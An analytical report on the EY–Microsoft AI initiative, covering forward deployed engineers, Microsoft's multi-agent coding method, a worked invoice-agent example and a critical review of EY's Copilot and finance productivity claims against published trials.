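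This argument is most convincing for a company that already runs on Microsoft 365 and Azure and plans to stay. Such a company loses little from EY's preference for Microsoft and gains from EY's experience. It can also get competing bids from Microsoft's other engineering partners, such as Accenture and KPMG. A company that hasn't chosen a supplier would learn little from such bids about whether Microsoft is the right one. However, EY has alliances with many other technology companies, so it can recommend one of them and still earn a fee.

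Even a committed Microsoft customer has to decide how much to buy. If the manufacturer upgrades all 3,000 office staff to E7 and only 1,000 use the new features, it wastes $936,000 a year at list price. It can avoid most of that waste by adding licences only as use grows. It can also ask EY to disclose any payments, credits or sales targets connected with Microsoft, and hire an adviser with no stake in the outcome to review the design before it signs.

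## How engineers and consultants carry out a client project

A client of the initiative gets a team of EY consultants and Microsoft forward deployed engineers. The engineers' job title comes from Palantir, an American software company whose early customers were mostly in intelligence and defence. *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?* dates the title to about two decades ago, while the investor Andrusko (2026), in *The Palantirization of everything*, dates the wider model to the early 2010s.

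### What a forward deployed engineer does

Many of Palantir's customers ran its software on their own premises, so Palantir needed people there to keep it working. According to a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), engineers started out doing this maintenance and later became responsible for customers' results. LeadDev noted that until 2016 Palantir reportedly had more of these engineers, called Deltas, than software engineers.

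If a manufacturer's invoices get stuck, a forward deployed engineer works in the payments office, finds out why, writes software to deal with the problem, and rewrites it when the clerks show that it doesn't work. This differs from product support, where an engineer repairs a fault, such as an invoice agent that has stopped reading scanned documents, and closes the case. It also differs from ordinary consulting, where a consultant might study the office and recommend a new process, or build a system to a specification that the client has already agreed to.

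These engineers should also improve the supplier's product. If three manufacturers need the same check for duplicate invoices, the supplier can build it in for everyone. In the Palantir forum thread *Who are Palantir FDEs?*, a user asked whether the title was a marketing myth. An engineer with 14 years in the role replied that this product feedback was central to the job, and complained that other companies were simply giving consultants and sales engineers a new title.

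In May 2026, Gergely argued in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the new jobs were becoming hard to distinguish from consulting. He read one Google advert as describing a job that was about a quarter coding, half connecting systems, and a quarter meetings. A former Palantir employee recalls in *Reflections on Palantir* that people once made a similar charge against that company, dismissing it as a consulting company posing as a software company.

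Microsoft's engineers did similar work before they had the title. Sources told Directions on Microsoft that the company's new engineering division looks like a makeover of its consulting arm and other existing groups. In an older talk, *"Code-With" Engineering Playbook*, Nocera described projects in which Microsoft's engineers built software with a customer's engineers over three to six months. Clients may therefore get experienced people. But neither EY nor Microsoft explained at the launch how lessons from a client would reach the teams that develop Copilot Studio or Foundry.

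The model is expensive to expand because each new client needs more engineers, whereas another software licence costs very little to supply. Good candidates are also scarce, since they must both write reliable software and argue with a finance director. Fore (2026) reports in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* that job adverts for the role rose more than 1,000% in a year. The median advertised salary was over $188,000, compared with about $145,000 for other software engineers.

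Custom systems also need maintenance. Suppose Microsoft assigns 100 engineers to the initiative and each project takes five of them six months. They could finish 40 projects a year. If each finished system takes up a quarter of one engineer's time, maintaining 200 systems would take half of the engineers' total time. Andrusko warns that suppliers who copy only the embedded engineers, without a common product underneath, end up with thousands of systems that nobody can maintain or upgrade. He recommends time limits, such as 90 days to get a system into use, and regularly turning custom code into templates. The industry products that EY and Microsoft plan to develop could help, because a project for a second manufacturer could start from the invoice checks built for the first.

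### Hypervelocity Engineering

In its launch release, EY (2026) said Microsoft's engineers would use a method called "Hypervelocity Engineering". Robin Cole, a vice-president of engineering at Microsoft, listed its three elements in an interview for TM Forum's *How CSPs can leverage AI’s promise of everything, all at once, everywhere*: small teams with expertise in several fields, AI tools for every member, and ready-made software to start from.

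The main tool is GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for programmers, which is separate from the Copilot in Word and Excel. Microsoft also publishes *HVE Core* (2025), a free library of instructions and specialised agents for GitHub Copilot.

The method is meant to prevent a common failure of AI coding tools. When a programmer asks for a large feature, the tool quickly writes code that looks right but doesn't match how the existing system works. For example, the manufacturer's order system may store each supplier's number under the name "vendor_no". If the tool uses "supplier_id" instead, the connection will fail.

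Microsoft therefore splits the work into research, planning, implementation and review, with a separate agent for each. The research agent reads the existing code and writes a report citing the files and lines it used, but it may not write any code for the program. The planning agent turns the report into a list of tasks, the implementing agent writes the code and logs its changes, and the reviewing agent checks the result against the research and the plan. According to Microsoft's *Understanding the RPI Workflow*, the programmer clears the conversation with the AI between phases, so each agent works from the written documents without the clutter of the earlier conversation.

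Microsoft's *Why the RPI Workflow Works* calls the improvement measurable but gives no measurements. It says the method feels slower at first but becomes natural by about the third feature.

Four Microsoft employees who built an AI system with a healthcare organisation give a more candid account in *Accelerating AI Development with GitHub Copilot* (Hillis, Johnson and colleagues, 2025). They reported that AI made some activities at least twice as fast and others at least twice as slow. It helped with charts, diagrams and documentation. It did badly at changing a large existing program, and once proposed more than 400 lines of code for a problem that an experienced developer solved in 200. Connecting an agent to a 1990s order system is closer to the work that went slowly. However, the team tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which are now badly out of date, so the slow tasks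 may have become much faster.

*HVE main page*, a draft for Microsoft's public engineering handbook, claims much larger gains, with products reaching the market 75% faster and productivity 2.5 times as high. It does not describe the trials behind these figures or the baseline used for comparison.

Even if the productivity figure is right, faster coding may not shorten a project by much. If coding takes a quarter of the team's time, as in Gergely's reading of the Google advert, making it 2.5 times as fast saves only 15% of the total. If AI also speeds up connecting systems by the same factor, the saving rises to 45%. Meetings and waiting for the security department to approve access still take as long as before.

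Microsoft's *AI-Assisted Project Lifecycle Overview* divides a project into nine stages, from setup to operations, and assigns roughly 35% of its tools to the stage where engineers write the software. None of the stages covers retraining the payments clerks, which is mainly EY's job in the joint teams.

### How EY wants the teams to work

In a May 2026 interview with Source Global Research, Paul Clark of EY said he wants EY's and Microsoft's people to arrive together after their months of preparation, with "no business cards", so that the client doesn't have to work out which company should solve a problem.

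He also argued that AI projects require more knowledge of a client's daily work than earlier technology projects did. He said executives could once leave much of the detail to contractors and concentrate on managing them, but with AI "you need to have the detail to make it work for you."

The interviewer asked how EY, with 400,000 people, would find the right experts now that it was adding Microsoft's. Clark said he wouldn't claim they would "get everything right first up", but he expected the model to evolve as the companies learned from clients.

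Clark told OODA Loop's source that the forward deployed engineers EY is training will work in mixed teams with Microsoft's. They could make the programme less dependent on how many engineers Microsoft can spare. But an EY engineer who finds a fault in Copilot Studio can only report it to Microsoft, so clients with mostly EY engineers will depend on how well the two companies pass on these reports. EY has not said how many engineers it will train or what they must be able to do.

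### An illustration: choosing the problem and mapping the work

The following project is invented. It uses the earlier example of a manufacturer with 20,000 invoices a month, offices in six countries and an old order system. EY and Microsoft have not published a project plan in this much detail, so the division of work is an assumption.

The finance director asks for an agent that checks every invoice. An EY consultant and the head of the payments office first measure how the clerks spend their time. About 14,000 invoices match the order and the delivery record and take two minutes each. The other 6,000 don't match and take twelve minutes each on average. The mismatched invoices make up 30% of the total but take 72% of the clerks' time.

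A third of the mismatches, 2,000 a month, come from the order system's overnight updates and take a clerk ten minutes each. If the office holds new invoices until the next morning, when the delivery records are up to date, each of those 2,000 will take two minutes. That saves about 270 hours a month without AI and leaves 1,400.

Piotr Kraus, a former Palantir engineer, told LeadDev that good forward deployed engineers question the solution a client asks for and propose another if the evidence supports it. But EY and Microsoft both earn more from an AI agent than from a cheap fix, such as a change to the office timetable, so the client should make sure that someone looks for cheap fixes.

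The consultant then writes down the problem, the current hours and error rate, and a target, such as cutting the 1,400 hours to 800 without increasing wrong payments. Microsoft's *Stage 2* adds technical research and a security plan at this point. Teams can go wrong by choosing a problem because it makes a good demonstration. They can also forget to measure the starting point, and then nobody can tell later whether the agent helped.

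Next, a consultant and an engineer sit beside the clerks and map the process. Consultants number the levels of detail in such maps. Level 2 might contain only "pay suppliers", and level 3 "check invoice against order". Clark wants knowledge at "level sixes and sevens". At that level, the team learns of a practice that the company's written rules don't mention: a clerk pays Polish hauliers up to 2% more than the agreed price, because their fuel surcharges change every week, but never does this for packaging suppliers.

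The finished map lists every exception and the manager who decided whether to keep it. If the team copies only the written rules, the agent will hold up hundreds of haulage invoices that the clerks used to pay. Clerks who expect the agent to replace them may also keep quiet about their exceptions. Clark said some executives regret their early emphasis on productivity, which didn't help their relations with staff.

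A team that maps existing work in detail can also end up automating pointless steps. Clark likes the saying that nobody got to the light bulb by continuously improving the candle. If the manufacturer's clerks type some invoices into two systems because the company once bought a competitor, the team should eliminate the second entry rather than build an agent to do it faster.

### Connecting, building and testing

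The manufacturer's IT staff and Microsoft's engineers connect the agent to the order system, the delivery records and the supplier contracts. They merge duplicate supplier records, and the purchasing department settles which prices are right. If 500 of the company's suppliers send 80% of the invoices, the team can clean up those suppliers' records first and leave the rest to the clerks for now.

The security manager gives the agent its own account and signs a list of what the agent may do. The agent can read orders and prices, and mark an invoice as approved or held, but it can't change bank details or release money. This stage often takes longer than planned. The one employee who understands the order system may be on leave, or the security department may take six weeks to approve access. An impatient team might then borrow a manager's account, as in a pilot, and never switch to the agent's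 own.

The engineers use AI in as few parts of the agent as they can. An ordinary program compares the amounts, because it does arithmetic more cheaply and reliably than a language model. The model reads the invoice and the emails about it, and suggests why the amounts differ. The engineers produce the software, automated tests and documentation.

The slowdown that Hillis and colleagues described could cause trouble here. Suppose the order system already converts currencies, but the AI coding tool writes a second converter. Both work on the day of delivery. A year later the finance department changes its rounding rule, a programmer updates only one converter, and thousands of invoices are a cent out. An experienced engineer who reviews the code has a good chance of catching the duplication before it causes errors.

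The team then tests the agent on 2,000 randomly chosen invoices from the previous year, whose correct outcomes the clerks have confirmed. The engineers must not have used these invoices while building the agent, or the test will overstate its accuracy. They also have to remove anything written after the clerk's decision, because the agent could copy the answer from a note such as "price agreed by phone, paid in full".

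Suppose the agent decides correctly on 1,894 of 2,000 invoices, holds 100 good ones and approves 6 bad ones. It is right 94.7% of the time, but that figure counts both kinds of mistake equally, even though their costs differ. At 20,000 invoices a month, the company could expect 60 wrong approvals and 1,000 needless holds. If each wrong approval loses $400, they cost $24,000. If each needless hold takes a clerk five minutes, at $40 an hour, the holds cost about $3,300. Stricter settings that doubled the needless holds but cut wrong approvals to one in 2,000 invoices would save the company nearly $17,000 a month.

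Fraud requires a different test because it is rare. If one invoice in 10,000 is fraudulent, a sample of 2,000 has an 82% chance of containing none, so the engineers and the company's internal auditors have to write their own fake invoices, for instance with changed bank details or hidden instructions to the AI.

### Approval, retraining and wider use

The finance director decides which invoices the agent may clear alone. EY's consultants can advise, but the company has to choose how much risk to take. Suppose the director sets the limit at $1,000 and uses the stricter settings. The table shows the clerks' work after the overnight fix, with and without the agent.

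| Type of invoice | Number a month | Minutes each without the agent | Minutes each with the agent | Hours a month with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches, up to $1,000, cleared by the agent alone | 10,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Matches, over $1,000, approved by a clerk | 4,000 | 2 | 1 | 67 |
| Matches, but the agent holds it by mistake | 2,000 | 2 | 5 | 167 |
| Does not match | 4,000 | 13 | 8 | 533 |

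The clerks' work falls from 1,400 hours a month to about 770. Much of the time saved is in handling the mismatches. The agent collects the documents and suggests a cause, but a clerk still decides.

A fraudster who learns of the limit can send invoices for $990, just below it, so the company can have clerks check a random 2% of the invoices that the agent clears. This takes about 17 hours a month. Clerks who approve the larger invoices may stop checking carefully after a hundred correct ones in a row, so the auditors can occasionally insert a false invoice to see whether anyone notices. The contracts determine who pays for a mistake that gets through.

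EY's change specialists and the head of the payments office then retrain the clerks. They write new instructions, practise difficult cases with the clerks, and teach them to recognise the agent's bad suggestions. They should also change how the office measures performance. A clerk who used to handle twelve invoices an hour now gets mostly mismatches, which take eight minutes each, so she handles seven or eight. If her manager still counts invoices, she will look lazy and may start approving whatever the agent suggests.

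The agent starts in one country. For the first few weeks, the clerks decide every invoice as before, without seeing the agent's recommendations, and the team compares those recommendations with the clerks' decisions. If the results hold up, the agent begins to clear small invoices, and the team moves on to the next office. The finance director also sets an error rate at which clerks go back to approving every invoice. New countries bring problems such as a tax invoice in a format that the test set didn't contain.

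If preparation, building and testing take four months and each of the six countries takes one, the project lasts ten months, much longer than the three to six months Nocera gave for Microsoft's joint projects. Microsoft wrote in May that its engineers would stay through "full-scale adoption", but a client should define that term in the contract. Otherwise the team might leave after the fourth country, with the two hardest still to do.

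### Handing over, and what the client still depends on

Hillis and colleagues note that customers have to maintain and extend the code that Microsoft's engineers write with them. They tested their documentation by having GitHub Copilot follow the instructions as a newcomer would, which exposed missing steps and outdated file locations. The manufacturer should receive the code, the tests, the process map and instructions for dealing with breakdowns.

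The company needs hands-on experience as well as documents to run the agent without the outside engineers. Two of its programmers should help build the agent from the start, then run it for a month while the engineers only watch. During that month, the programmers should make a real change, such as adding a new tax rate, without help. If they can't, the handover has failed, and it is better to find out while the engineers are still there.

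The company may struggle to afford such people for a single agent. After the random checks, the agent saves about 620 hours a month, worth roughly $296,000 a year at $40 an hour. It costs $96,000 a year to run at 40 cents an invoice, so the net saving is $200,000, less than the $250,000 cost of a full-time engineer, including overheads. If four similar agents share the engineer, each agent's share of the cost is $62,500 and the company still saves money. A client with only one agent will therefore probably have to buy maintenance from EY, Microsoft or another supplier, while a client with several can employ its own team. The Palantir engineer who answered Denis was most enthusiastic about customers that set up their own forward deployed teams.

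Even a company with good engineers will depend on Microsoft's products. It can take its process map, rules and test invoices to another provider, but it would have to rebuild workflows made in Power Platform and agents made in Copilot Studio. It will also have to keep up with Microsoft's changes. When Microsoft replaces the AI model behind the agent, for example, the agent may start treating some invoices differently. Rerunning the 2,000 test invoices would cost about $800 and show most of the differences before they affect a supplier.

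The engineers' working methods change quickly too. Microsoft's *HVE Core* (2026) warns users to treat the library as a source of ideas and not to make working systems depend on it, because updates may break older work. Microsoft suggests that users adapt the parts they need and maintain their own version, which the open-source licence permits. A client should ask for that version at the handover.

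Clark hopes that in two or three years clients will find it much easier to adopt new models and controls. He said that adopting them now may feel "a little bit like a step into some of the unknown".

### Clients and results since the launch

As of early December 2026, neither EY nor Microsoft appears to have publicly named a client served under the initiative or published a measured result from one. Clark did not name the early clients he mentioned.

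EY's web page on the alliance promotes the initiative and includes many client stories, such as its work for the Dublin hospital St James's and the Earth-data company Xoople. EY does not say that any of this work was part of the initiative. Some of it clearly predates the initiative, such as EY's work on Discovery's tax department after the media company bought its rival Scripps.

EY has disclosed more about its products, several of which work with software from SAP, the German company whose programs many large firms use for accounting and logistics. One group of agents helps finance departments close their books by comparing records and explaining differences, and another product monitors stock and drafts purchase orders. EY says its teams found more than 175 promising ideas for using agents in SAP processes, but it names no clients and reports no savings from these products.

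Microsoft has named customers of its own engineering division, including the American farm cooperative Land O'Lakes and the consumer goods company Unilever, according to CIO Dive. Microsoft also quotes a BMW executive who praises BMW's work with Microsoft. These examples show that large companies want Microsoft's engineers, but not what EY adds.

The lack of published results is only weak evidence that the initiative is doing badly. A ten-month project that began in May would still be running, and many clients don't want competitors to know about their payments office. Without published results, a prospective client has to ask EY for private references or judge the offer mainly by the results EY reports from its own staff and departments.

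## What EY's Copilot figures show

As Client Zero, EY first rolled out Copilot to 150,000 of its people. In its May release, EY gave one result from that rollout, a 15% gain in productivity. Microsoft listed seven results in its blog post of the same day. Neither company published how it measured any of them.

| Figure | What it measures | What the companies left out |
|---|---|---|
| 15% productivity gain | Unclear: output, time or opinion | What "productivity" means and what EY compared |
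| 94% use Copilot each month | Use | What counts as use |
| 85% use it each week | Use | What counts as use |
| 63% use it three or more days a week | Use | Which weeks EY counted |
| 81% report saving time | Opinion | How much time, and how many people answered |
| 84% move that time to higher-value work | Opinion | Who decides which work has higher value |
| 73% report better output | Opinion | Whether anyone checked the output |

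The usage figures are the easiest to believe, because Microsoft gives customers a dashboard that counts active Copilot users. But an active user may use Copilot very little. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), a trial across the British government, counted anyone who had used Copilot at least once in the past 30 days as active. If EY used the same definition, the 94% would include an auditor who only asked Copilot to summarise one email in that period.

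Use on three or more days a week is a better sign that people find Copilot worthwhile. EY's weekly figure is high by past standards. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports that 38% of people given a licence in an international trial in 2023 and 2024 used Copilot in an average week. EY also worked hard to get people to use it. *From pilot to practice*, published by EY, says its Canadian firm encouraged staff to spend 30 to 60 minutes a week experimenting with Copilot.

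The opinion figures don't measure how much time EY's staff saved. Someone who saves two minutes a week and someone who saves five hours can both answer yes. The 84% may also cover only the 81% who reported saving time, in which case about 68% of all respondents (0.81 × 0.84) moved time to better work.

### Where the 15% comes from

The 15% figure is much older than the initiative. It appears in an undated Microsoft post on how EY builds AI agents, probably from June or July 2025. The post cites Microsoft's earnings call of 30 April 2025 and mentions a feature released in June. A post with a higher serial number on the same site, Patton (2025), *What's new in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, is dated 31 July.

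At that time 100,000 people at EY had Copilot. Microsoft credited the 15% to EY.ai, the chat assistant EYQ and Copilot together. In August, when EY had 150,000 seats, it repeated the figure in its guide for prospective Copilot customers and credited EYQ and Copilot. EY's May 2026 release described a deployment to 150,000 Copilot users, "recording a 15% boost in productivity", and didn't mention EYQ. The reported gain stayed at 15% even though the number of users had grown by half and the release named only one of the three tools originally credited.

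The companies have never said how much of the gain came from Copilot, which a client planning to buy it needs to know. EY's figures may have an innocent explanation. EY may have measured the gain once, in an early group, and repeated the result. People who joined later may have gained about as much, or someone may have shortened the sentence for a press release.

EYQ could account for much of the gain. By March 2025 it had more than 167,000 monthly users, according to Microsoft's *AI the EY way*, and staff used it to write proposals, answer HR questions and produce content in EY's style. Katherine Boiciuc, EY's technology chief for Oceania, said Copilot was for creative work while EYQ "focuses on production and execution". Suppose a tax adviser saves 72 minutes in an eight-hour day, 40 of them with EYQ and 32 with Copilot. A client that buys only Copilot should then expect a gain of about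 7%.

In both 2025 texts, the companies described the 15% as "time that's now being reinvested", so it is probably an estimate of time saved rather than a count of finished tax returns or audits. Such estimates often come from asking staff how much time they saved.

EY has published other figures that don't match the 15%. Its Canadian firm, with 6,500 licensed users, reported a 10% rise in productivity and said high adopters saved up to 3.2 hours a week. Someone who does 40 hours of work in 36.8 hours is 8.7% more productive, so on these numbers the high adopters gained less than the firm as a whole. The 10% may include better quality or come from a different survey. About 60% of the Canadian licence holders used Copilot weekly, compared with 85% in the global figures.

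At the other extreme, EY's global head of tax, Marna Ricker, cited savings of "up to 14 hours a week", over a third of a normal working week. Going Concern's *EY's Vice Chair of Tax Says AI is Saving Professionals* noted that she gave the figure in an advertising interview with Microsoft. Because the figure is a maximum, it could reflect an unusually large saving by one adviser.

In the customer guide, EY also reports a 30% productivity gain for its programmers, who use GitHub Copilot. On its sales page, *Microsoft Copilot Implementation Services*, EY says that Copilot saves 70% of the effort in half of its new application development, and that 92% of employees want to keep using their tools regularly. EY doesn't explain how it got these numbers either.

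### What better-documented trials found

The British government published its methods along with its results. It gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants from September to December 2024, and the Government Digital Service asked them how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. The answers ranged from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The researchers took the middle of each range, counted the top answer as 60 minutes, and got an average of 26 minutes.

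Staff had to guess how long their work would have taken without Copilot, and there was no comparison group. Only 7,115 people answered. If people who liked Copilot were more likely to reply, the average is too high. In the extreme case, where nobody else saved any time, the average would fall to about nine minutes.

The Department for Work and Pensions was one of the participating departments. Its report, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), compared survey answers from 1,716 users with those of 2,535 colleagues who had no licence. After adjusting for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, so the adjustment may not have removed all of the difference between the groups.

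The department's users gave similar opinions to EY's. About 90% said Copilot saved them time, compared with 81% at EY, and 73% of both groups said it improved their work. Yet 19 minutes is only 4% of an eight-hour day. EY could therefore have got the same survey results even if the true gain were far below 15%.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) gives another reason to doubt raw estimates of time saved. The pilot had 1,000 licences, and 300 people returned a diary of how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators then subtracted time spent on output that nobody used and on tasks people did only because they had Copilot. The average saving fell from two hours to 36 minutes for a data analysis task, and from 48 minutes to zero for a presentation.

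The department found no robust evidence that the saved time raised productivity, though it had collected little data on that question. It also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. The Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and took under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for the others. In Excel they were slower and less accurate. With so few people, differences in skill could explain either result.

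### What happened when a lottery decided who got Copilot

Researchers can rule out differences between volunteers and their colleagues by assigning licences at random. Edelman, Ngwe and Peng did this early on in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Information Worker Productivity*, giving 310 people made-up tasks such as catching up on a missed meeting. In a real job, people also have to work out which of their tasks the tool suits.

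*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested Copilot at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A lottery decided which of 7,137 workers received a licence. Microsoft, which employs most of the researchers, measured the results from its software's activity records rather than workers' estimates. Workers with a licence spent 1.3 hours less on email each week, out of nearly 12. They spent as long in meetings as before and completed about as many documents. The researchers could not see what anyone wrote, so they could not judge its quality.

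Many of these workers rarely opened Copilot. Dillon and colleagues estimated that those who used it in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours. They divided the effect of receiving a licence, 1.29 hours, by the increase in the share of regular users that the licences caused, which their results imply was about 36 percentage points. Comparing regular users directly with everyone else would have brought back the problem of volunteers. The method assumes that occasional users saved no time, so the estimate is too high if they saved a little.

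The researchers revised the paper in 2026. According to Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, they now estimate that in the second half of the trial, Copilot saved about two hours a week for people who used it at all and 1.4 hours for everyone offered a licence. They still found no clear change in how many tasks people did.

The table converts the main results into minutes, assuming an eight-hour day and a five-day week, and treating each percentage as a share of working time.

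| Group | Reported gain | Minutes a day | Share of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY worldwide | 15% | 72 | 15% |
| EY Canada | 10% | 48 | 10% |
| British government trial | 26 minutes a day | 26 | 5.4% |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 19 minutes a day | 19 | 4% |
| Randomised trial, regular users | 3.6 hours of email a week | 43 | 9% |
| Randomised trial, all licence holders | 1.3 hours of email a week | 16 | 3.3% |

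EY's gain is nearly three times the British average. The gap is slightly smaller if EY means output per hour, because someone who produces 15% more per hour finishes an eight-hour day's work about 63 minutes early. The figure is not impossible, since regular users in the randomised trial saved 43 minutes on email alone and EY's staff spend much of their time reading and writing. But an average of 72 minutes across 100,000 people in mid-2025 would have been far above anything in the trials, and EY has given no evidence for it.

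All these trials ended by March 2025 and tested much weaker AI models than today's, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Copilot may save EY's staff more than 15% today, but EY's figure is nearly as old as the trials, so it can't show that either.

### The newest studies

There is little published evidence from 2026 on Copilot in ordinary office work. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) reports a survey that asked scientific and administrative staff twice how useful they found Copilot. Both groups were positive, and the scientists' ratings rose significantly between the surveys, but these ratings are opinions, as is EY's 81% figure.

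The evidence for programmers is stronger. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 software engineers at Microsoft for 43 weeks. They counted completed pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for inclusion in a program. They compared each engineer's weeks with that engineer's other weeks, so differences in talent could not distort the result, and they adjusted for time spent coding. Engineers completed an estimated 40.5% more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest GitHub Copilot use than in weeks without it.

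The study counts finished work, which EY's published figures do not, but it isn't an experiment. Engineers may use AI most in the weeks when their tasks suit it, and a pull request can be anything from a typo fix to a rebuilt payment system. A client also can't apply the 40.5% to Copilot in Word or Outlook, because a programmer can run tests on AI-written code within minutes, while a tax adviser may have to read an AI-written memo line by line.

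### Accenture's figures

Accenture, another Microsoft partner, makes even bolder claims. Microsoft's *Accenture is rolling out Copilot to a workforce the size of Denver* gives 2025 company data covering 200,000 users, in which some 97% of employees reported completing routine tasks 15 times faster and 53% reported significant improvements in productivity and efficiency. In one group of about 200,000 licence holders, 89% used Copilot each month and 84% said they would "deeply miss" it.

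If routine tasks take up one hour of an eight-hour day, doing them 15 times faster saves 56 minutes, or about 12% of the day. Most people would call that a significant improvement, but only about half of Accenture's staff reported one. The tasks may have been very short, or employees may have agreed with a phrase in a questionnaire without timing anything. The Next Web reported the claim as "up to 15 times faster", which is much weaker.

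Avanade, a joint venture of Accenture and Microsoft, reports a figure closer to output. Salespeople who actively use its Copilot-based research tool generate 43% more sales opportunities than colleagues who don't. But the tool may not explain the whole difference, because ambitious salespeople may be the first to try it.

### Why saved minutes can disappear

Suppose ten tax advisers at EY each save 26 minutes a day. Together they save more than four hours a day, about half of a full-time job. But each adviser has only 26 minutes free, so EY can't cut a post or move someone to another client without rearranging the work. If all ten send their drafts to the same partner for approval, faster drafting only makes her queue longer.

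Copilot can also move work from one person to another. If an adviser saves 20 minutes by using it to write a long memo, but ten colleagues each spend three extra minutes reading the memo, EY loses ten minutes overall. The adviser would truthfully report a saving, and the colleagues would probably not connect their extra reading time with Copilot. In the Department for Business and Trade's pilot, colleagues without licences noticed no gain in productivity among those who had them.

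Boiciuc described an EY scheme called Thrive Time, under which staff can use some of the time AI frees to learn, volunteer or improve their work-life balance. This may benefit staff and help EY keep them, but it won't increase the number of audits they finish. EY says it reinvested its 15% in client work and learning. An auditor who spends a spare hour checking more invoices may do a better audit for the same fee, so the benefit wouldn't appear in EY's revenue or costs.

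EY's own research suggests that companies often use the time AI saves for other things. EY (2025) surveyed 500 senior decision-makers in the United States and found that organisations more often used their AI gains for growth, training and further AI than for job cuts. EY (2025) also surveyed 15,000 employees in 29 countries and found that 88% used AI at work, but 64% thought their workload had grown over the past year. Workloads can grow for many reasons, but this result doesn't suggest that many employees have time to spare.

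Broader studies have also found little effect beyond the individual. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers, including accountants, and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours, according to Fortune (2025). Most executives in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on their firms' productivity.

Copilot can be worth buying even if it saves much less than 72 minutes a day. For an employee who costs $60 an hour, the $99 monthly list price of E7 equals the cost of about five minutes of work per working day. Whether managers have a use for the saved time therefore matters more to a client than whether the gain is 5% or 15%.

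### How EY could test the claim

While EY was extending Copilot to the rest of its staff this year, it could easily have chosen by lottery which teams got licences first. The teams still waiting would have been a fair comparison group. Now that nearly everyone has a licence, EY could take Copilot away from some teams for a few months, but people who have got used to it may work more slowly without it than they did before they had it. That would make the gain from Copilot look too large.

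The next product would be easier to test. Researchers at Harvard Business School registered such a trial for February 2026, titled *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*. They planned to compare standard Copilot with a centrally built AI agent and with agents built using local knowledge, measuring quality and productivity at a large company.

EY should assign whole teams at random, because colleagues share work and tips. For tax teams, it could measure the hours spent on each return, the errors that reviewers find, and the days between receiving a client's documents and filing the return. The reviewers should not know which teams had the new tool. Timesheets alone would be unreliable, since staff may record the budgeted hours rather than the hours they worked. EY should also count everyone in the teams that received the tool, including those who never opened it, because it pays for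 their licences too.

The test wouldn't have to be large. Suppose 200 teams get the tool and 200 do not, and the hours per return typically vary by 25% between teams. EY could then measure the average difference to within about five percentage points, enough to tell a 15% gain from a 5% one. With ten people in each team, the test would involve 4,000 people, or 1% of EY's staff. EY should publish its plan before the test starts and let outside researchers analyse the data.

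A client can also run its own test. If it plans to buy 3,000 licences, it can start with 1,000, give them to randomly chosen teams, and compare those teams' work with that of the other teams before it pays for the rest.

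## What EY's finance, tax and audit figures show

EY's May release also gave results from three departments that had rebuilt parts of their own work with Microsoft's products. The finance team reported large savings of time and money, though most of the reported gain came from ordinary workflow software. The tax practice reported up to 90% less manual work. Microsoft has published accounts of how the finance and tax systems work, so outsiders can check these claims much more thoroughly than the 15% figure for Copilot. The audit practice reported how many people and audits its new AI agents reach, which doesn't measure a gain.

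### PowerPost and the 95%

EY wrote that it had modernised its finance operations with Power Platform and added AI agents made in Copilot Studio. It credited this work with "95% faster lead times" and a cut of more than 37% in operating costs, but didn't name the system. Microsoft's *EY transforms its global finance operations with innovative apps and AI-driven agents* (2025) gives matching figures for PowerPost, an app for making entries in EY's general ledger.

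The general ledger is a company's master record of its financial transactions. If an EY office uses electricity in June but gets the bill in July, an accountant makes an entry that adds the estimated cost to June's expenses and the same amount to what the office owes. The two amounts must match, and a manager usually has to approve the entry.

Microsoft's *EY helps enable entry at source for a global finance process* (2022) describes how EY used to record ledger entries. An accountant prepared the entry in Excel and emailed it to a manager, who sent it back if she wanted more information. After she approved it, an outside vendor checked the data and returned anything that looked wrong. Another company's software then loaded the entry into SAP, the system that holds EY's ledger. The people at either end of the process often worked in different time zones, and an entry could take more than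 a day or two to reach the ledger.

The PowerPost process doesn't need an AI model at any step. The accountant fills in the entry in the app or uploads the Excel file. The app compares each field with data from SAP and checks that debits and credits balance. The manager sees the entry in the same app, and when she approves it, an automated workflow sends it to SAP. If SAP rejects the entry, the accountant gets a notice to correct it. Otherwise he gets a link to the finished posting.

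If an entry used to take two days, a 95% cut in lead time shortens it to about two and a half hours. But an entry spent most of those two days waiting in somebody's inbox. If the accountant, the manager and the vendor used to spend 30 minutes on it between them and now spend 20, EY saves ten minutes of work, even though the entry is posted nearly two days sooner. This probably explains why costs fell much less than lead times. Faster posting still helps at the end of the month, when the finance team can't close the books until the last entries are in.

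The 37% saving refers to the cost of posting entries, not the cost of EY's finance operations as a whole. Part of it came from fees for the software that PowerPost replaced, so a client that pays no such fees wouldn't get that part of the saving.

EY had forecast nearly the same results four years before the initiative. In June 2022, after a pilot with 250 users, it expected PowerPost to cut lead times by more than 95% and costs by more than 30%, according to Microsoft. By November 2025 the app had more than 2,000 users, and Microsoft reported that it had cut lead times by 95% and costs by more than 37%. The higher cost figure suggests that someone recalculated it from actual use, but the 95% may be either a new measurement or a repeat of the forecast.

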